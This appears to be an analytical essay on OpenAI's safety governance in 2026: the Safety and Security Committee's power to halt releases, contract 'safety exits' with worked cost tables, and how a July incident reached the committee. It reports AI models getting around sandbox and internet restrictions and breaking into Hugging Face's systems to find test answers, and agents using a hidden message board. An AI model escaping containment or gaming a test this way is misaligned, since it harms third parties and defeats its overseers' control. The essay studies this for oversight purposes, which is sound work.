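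After the attack, OpenAI had many more facts to share. It gave Bonta's office the figure of more than 80 incidents, but it isn't clear from the complaint whether it did so in a meeting, a letter or a response to a subpoena. Bonta claims he couldn't get the details behind the figure. If he is right, a company can attend every meeting and still leave a regulator unable to check what it says. Meetings would be more useful if OpenAI had to deliver a written list of all known incidents a week beforehand, with someone responsible for its accuracy. Bonta's staff could then choose a few and ask for the original records.

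Meetings may help the Foundation's directors more than they help the attorney general, because directors who know that a state lawyer will question them have a reason to question executives beforehand. But now that Bonta has sued, lawyers for both defendants will probably advise their clients to say less at such meetings and put less in writing.

The lawsuit also makes the Foundation a defendant alongside the PBC, which it is supposed to oversee, and any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable money. The complaint's introduction calls them both "OpenAI" and doesn't distinguish what the Foundation's directors knew from what executives knew. That difference could matter a great deal to the Foundation's defense. The Foundation may need its own lawyers to establish it, because a firm that represents both defendants could hardly argue that the PBC's executives had kept the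 Foundation uninformed.

Other states can also ask what the directors knew. In an August subpoena about the July attack, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and board members. If either state obtains the directors' papers or sworn testimony, this material could provide the first detailed public evidence of what the Foundation has learned from executives since the recapitalization.

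## Keeping the power to stop a release

A safety committee can fully understand a model's dangers and still be unable to hold it back, because the company can't afford the delay. Executives often determine whether the company can afford one long before the committee meets, when they promise a supplier fixed payments or a partner a launch date.

### What a three-month delay costs

The fictional company still owes $2 billion for computing every three months, even if the servers stand idle. Suppose its chief executive has also promised a software company that the next model will be ready on 1 October. The software company has paid $1 billion in advance. It can charge $100 million for each month of delay, and after two months it can cancel and get its money back. In September, the mission board's safety committee sees worrying test results and wants to delay the model by three months. The company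 has $2 billion in the bank.

Both contracts could have included a *safety exit*, a clause that excuses the company if the committee delays a model on safety grounds. Suppose the supplier had agreed that during such a delay the company could postpone half of its payments until the end of the contract, for a 5% fee. The software company had agreed to give up its late fees and its right to cancel. The company's cash over the three months, in billions of dollars, would look like this:

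| | Launch on time | Delay without exits | Delay with exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing products, after other costs | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Sales of the new model | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Late fees | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Advance payment returned | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Change in cash** | **+0.4** | **−2.4** | **−0.1** |

Without the exits, the company needs $2.4 billion and has only $2 billion, so the committee can hold back the model only if the company can quickly borrow the difference. With the exits, the company needs $100 million. It still owes the supplier $1.05 billion later, so the delay leaves it $1.55 billion worse off than an on-time launch, compared with $2.8 billion without the exits. Most of the remaining cost is lost sales, which the exits don't cover.

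Suppose an early release could cause $20 billion of harm, and three more months of testing would prevent it. Without the exits, a board that simply compared costs would delay the release if it put the chance of harm above 14%, and with them that threshold would fall to about 8%.

### What the SSC can decide

Three paragraphs of the MOU with the California Attorney General set out how the SSC can intervene. Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they couldn't approve a release merely because a delay would cost stockholders $2.8 billion. But they could reasonably argue that a bankrupt company can't pursue its mission, which means a large enough cost can still affect the decision.

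Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The right covers safety processes for both "model development and deployment". It has to be consistent with practice before the recapitalization, but the MOU doesn't describe that practice. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it.

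Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release. This power is valuable even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds, because a threshold covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

The committee could only make recommendations to the board when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He left the committee that September, when the board gave it the authority that paragraph 9 refers to.

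### Training, testing and internal use

Releases are the only thing paragraph 11 expressly lets the SSC halt. But OpenAI trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, and its staff may use it in that time. A capable model can do damage at any of these stages. The PBC could argue that halting a release is the strongest measure the SSC can order, so the committee can't stop a training run. The SSC could answer that paragraph 9 covers development too.

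The SSC has the better argument from the wording, but the reference to earlier practice could weaken that argument if the committee previously reviewed only releases. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* mentions one release review, of the o1 model in 2024.

OpenAI's own policies give the SSC a more distant role. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to internal use.

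OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Giving the SSC a vote at the first review would close much of the gap, if the committee doesn't already have one.

### Staff and time

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the MOU gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. OpenAI says the committee receives regular technical reports and meets the company's safety and security staff, so the committee's view of a model depends heavily on how well those employees do their work.

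The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Specialists may judge each danger better under this arrangement, but the SSC then has to combine their assessments itself or rely on Jain to do it.

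The committee is also too slow for emergencies. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new procedures that require staff who receive an alert to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Part-time directors couldn't meet that quickly, so employees should be able to stop a run on their own. Restarting is rarely as urgent, so the SSC could reserve that decision for itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but doesn't say whether the SSC will be involved.

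### When the SSC learned of the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how quickly a serious safety problem reaches the SSC. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model that it never intended to release. To prevent the attack, the SSC would have had to know what was going wrong and intervene in the testing, because halting a release would not have helped.

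Some OpenAI employees saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July. The leaders responsible for the investigation did not know about the message board, and cyber testing resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

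The SSC knew of the attack by 24 July at the latest. That day, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee may have known several days earlier, because OpenAI (2026) also said in its announcement of 21 July, which it later updated, that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new security controls and their effects. None of these accounts gives the date when the SSC first heard of the attack, or when the full board of the Foundation or the PBC learned of it.

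More than eight weeks passed between the first warning that employees noticed and the first dated evidence that the SSC was involved. This doesn't mean executives hid anything from the committee. The May warning hadn't even reached the leaders who handled the 5 July investigation, and directors who received every security alert would soon stop reading them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company initially understood the attack "primarily as a security issue". But the SSC is responsible for security as well as safety, so it could require notice within a day whenever a model gets out of an isolated test, whichever team discovers it.

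Little is public about what the SSC did next. OpenAI said in late July that it would take its completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The technical report says that response teams reported regularly to executive leadership and that the investigation went through the company's usual safety governance. The report doesn't describe any finding or order by the SSC, or any vote by either board.

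Outside investigators did not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the decisions of 27 June and 5 July and the SSC's first briefing. Mowshowitz also complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The SSC could commission a separate account of who knew about each warning and why it went no further. Paul Christiano could review that account without having to defend his own conduct, because he joined the committee only in September.

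### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped important work several times in 2026. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI had determined on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Sabin reports that OpenAI also delayed Astra's release.

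On 20 September a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The September pause ended on 1 October.

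Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests.

The published accounts say little about who made these decisions:

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Stated role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the test continue | On-call staff | None |
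| 7 July | Resume cyber testing | Not named | None |
| 25 July | Stop the research model | "OpenAI" | Overseeing the incident review |
| Announced 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | "We" | None |
| September | Pause work on the most capable models | "We" | None |
| Reported 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Not named, though Jain explained it | None |

"We" could include the SSC, which may have approved some of these pauses or privately demanded them. If it did, OpenAI could strengthen public confidence in the committee by saying so. If executives decided alone, the pauses are evidence of their caution but not of the committee's power.

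The pauses are also evidence that commercial commitments don't make stopping impossible. OpenAI had promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and still paused. But apart from the largest training run, these pauses lasted two weeks or less, and the company may have been able to use some of the idle servers for other work. A three-month delay to a model that customers were waiting for would cost far more. It would also test the SSC better if the committee wanted the delay and executives opposed it.

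### Writing a safety exit

Many contracts excuse delays caused by events outside a company's control, such as earthquakes or government orders. A company's own decision to keep testing a model would probably not qualify, so the parties need to write a separate clause that excuses the company if it holds back a model for safety reasons.

The exit should specify who can use it, which payments and deadlines it suspends, and for how long. A committee of directors who don't run the company is a better choice than the chief executive, because partners would suspect that a chief executive's "safety delay" meant an unfinished product. The fictional company might allow six months per model and require the committee to give its reasons in writing.

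Those reasons would be easier to check if the company already kept a written safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote in September that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though its own framework was still unfinished. With a safety case, the committee could invoke the exit by identifying the part of the argument that no longer holds. In the September incident, for example, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

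The committee can ask for an exit only if it hears about the deal early. It would see the proposed launch date and minimum payments in the fictional company's contract register once the two sides exchanged written terms. The committee should then approve the safety terms before the two sides agree on a price. Once the supplier has accepted $8 billion a year, it will treat an exit as a new concession, and the chief executive will be reluctant to reopen the deal.

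He could instead ask each partner at the outset for two prices, one with the exit and one without. Suppose the two exits together cost $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years, and would save the company $1.25 billion if there was one three-month delay. On average, they would pay for themselves if the chance of one such delay in five years was above 40%. They might be worth buying even if the chance was lower, because they would also keep the company from running out of cash.

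An exit doesn't protect a company that depends on a single partner. If the partner dislikes a delay, it can refuse to renew its contract or hire the company's staff, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. The fictional company's mission board could refuse exclusive contracts and limit any one supplier to, say, 40% of its computing. Using several suppliers may cost more, and the company still couldn't afford a delay if all of them charged for idle servers.

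### Objections from partners and investors

A computing supplier would have good reason to resist a safety exit. It may have borrowed billions to build the data center, and its lenders expect regular payments. The fictional supplier still gets all its money plus a fee, and its lenders know from the six-month limit how long they might have to wait. If the lenders still refused, the company could keep a cash reserve for delays instead. It would need at least $2.4 billion to cover the delay in the example, and it couldn't spend that money on research.

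The software company may worry instead that the AI company could invent a safety problem because it was late or had found a better customer. The software company may have planned its own product around the launch date. The contract could therefore require the AI company, when it stops a release for safety, to hold back the same model from everyone, including its own users. An independent expert, bound to secrecy, could also check the committee's reasons.

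Investors could object that an exit makes it too easy for the committee to delay a model. Fried and Reiter's criticism of guardians applies here, since the committee's members wouldn't personally lose the $1.5 billion in sales. Delays would also hurt customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that OpenAI's pauses will mean longer waits for advanced AI agents.

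A time limit and written reasons would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a committee could still delay a release for six months over a danger that turned out to be minor. The full mission board could review each delay every month and end it if the evidence no longer supported it.

Investors also lose money when a company stops too late. After the July attack, OpenAI reported great cost and research delays, and it now faces California's lawsuit. It estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. An earlier pause might not have prevented all of this, but it would probably have cost less than dealing with the attack afterward.

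Competition is a harder objection to answer. If a rival released an equally dangerous model during the delay, the public would face much the same risk and the more cautious company would have lost customers. This is a strong argument against waiting indefinitely for certainty, but a weaker one against taking three months to fix a known fault, because the company would still prevent the harm its own model might do.
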